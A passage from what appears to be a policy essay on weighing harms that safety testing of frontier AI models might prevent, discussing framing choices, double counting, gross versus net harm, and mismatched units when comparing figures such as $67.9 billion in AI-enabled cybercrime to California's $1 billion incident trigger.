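These amounts need to be multiplied by the share of harm traceable to frontier models and by the fraction of that harm that testing could prevent. With the guesses used earlier, a team working on deepfakes would prevent $825 million of harm if victims' distress lasted five years, while a team working on epidemics would prevent $680 million. Giving extra weight to large events raises the epidemic figure to at least $6.8 billion. The choice of framing can therefore change which harm an assessor should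 test for first, even when people agree on the facts.

Anyone who uses such a table should check for double counting. The totals for fraud and cybercrime overlap, as do those for epidemics and mass death. The same problem affects estimates of what testing prevents. Criminals can use a stolen password to start a ransomware attack, so stopping the theft may prevent both crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this link but add the two kinds of attack together as if they were independent.

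Another common error is to compare *gross harm* instead of *net harm*. For example, Anterola and colleagues' total of $67.9 billion for AI-enabled cyberattacks is gross because it leaves out defensive AI. The benefits of testing need a similar correction. If testing leads a developer to add a filter that blocks $100 million of fraud, but scammers commit $80 million of it with another model, the filter has prevented only $20 million. If the filter also stops honest customers from doing work worth $30 million, the net result is a loss of $10 million.

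The last check is whether both figures in a comparison cover the same unit. The $67.9 billion figure for AI-enabled cybercrime is about 68 times California's $1 billion trigger, but the comparison is misleading because the first figure is the total for a year's attacks and the second applies to one incident. It would also be a mistake to conclude that fraud doesn't matter because no single scam has cost $1 billion.
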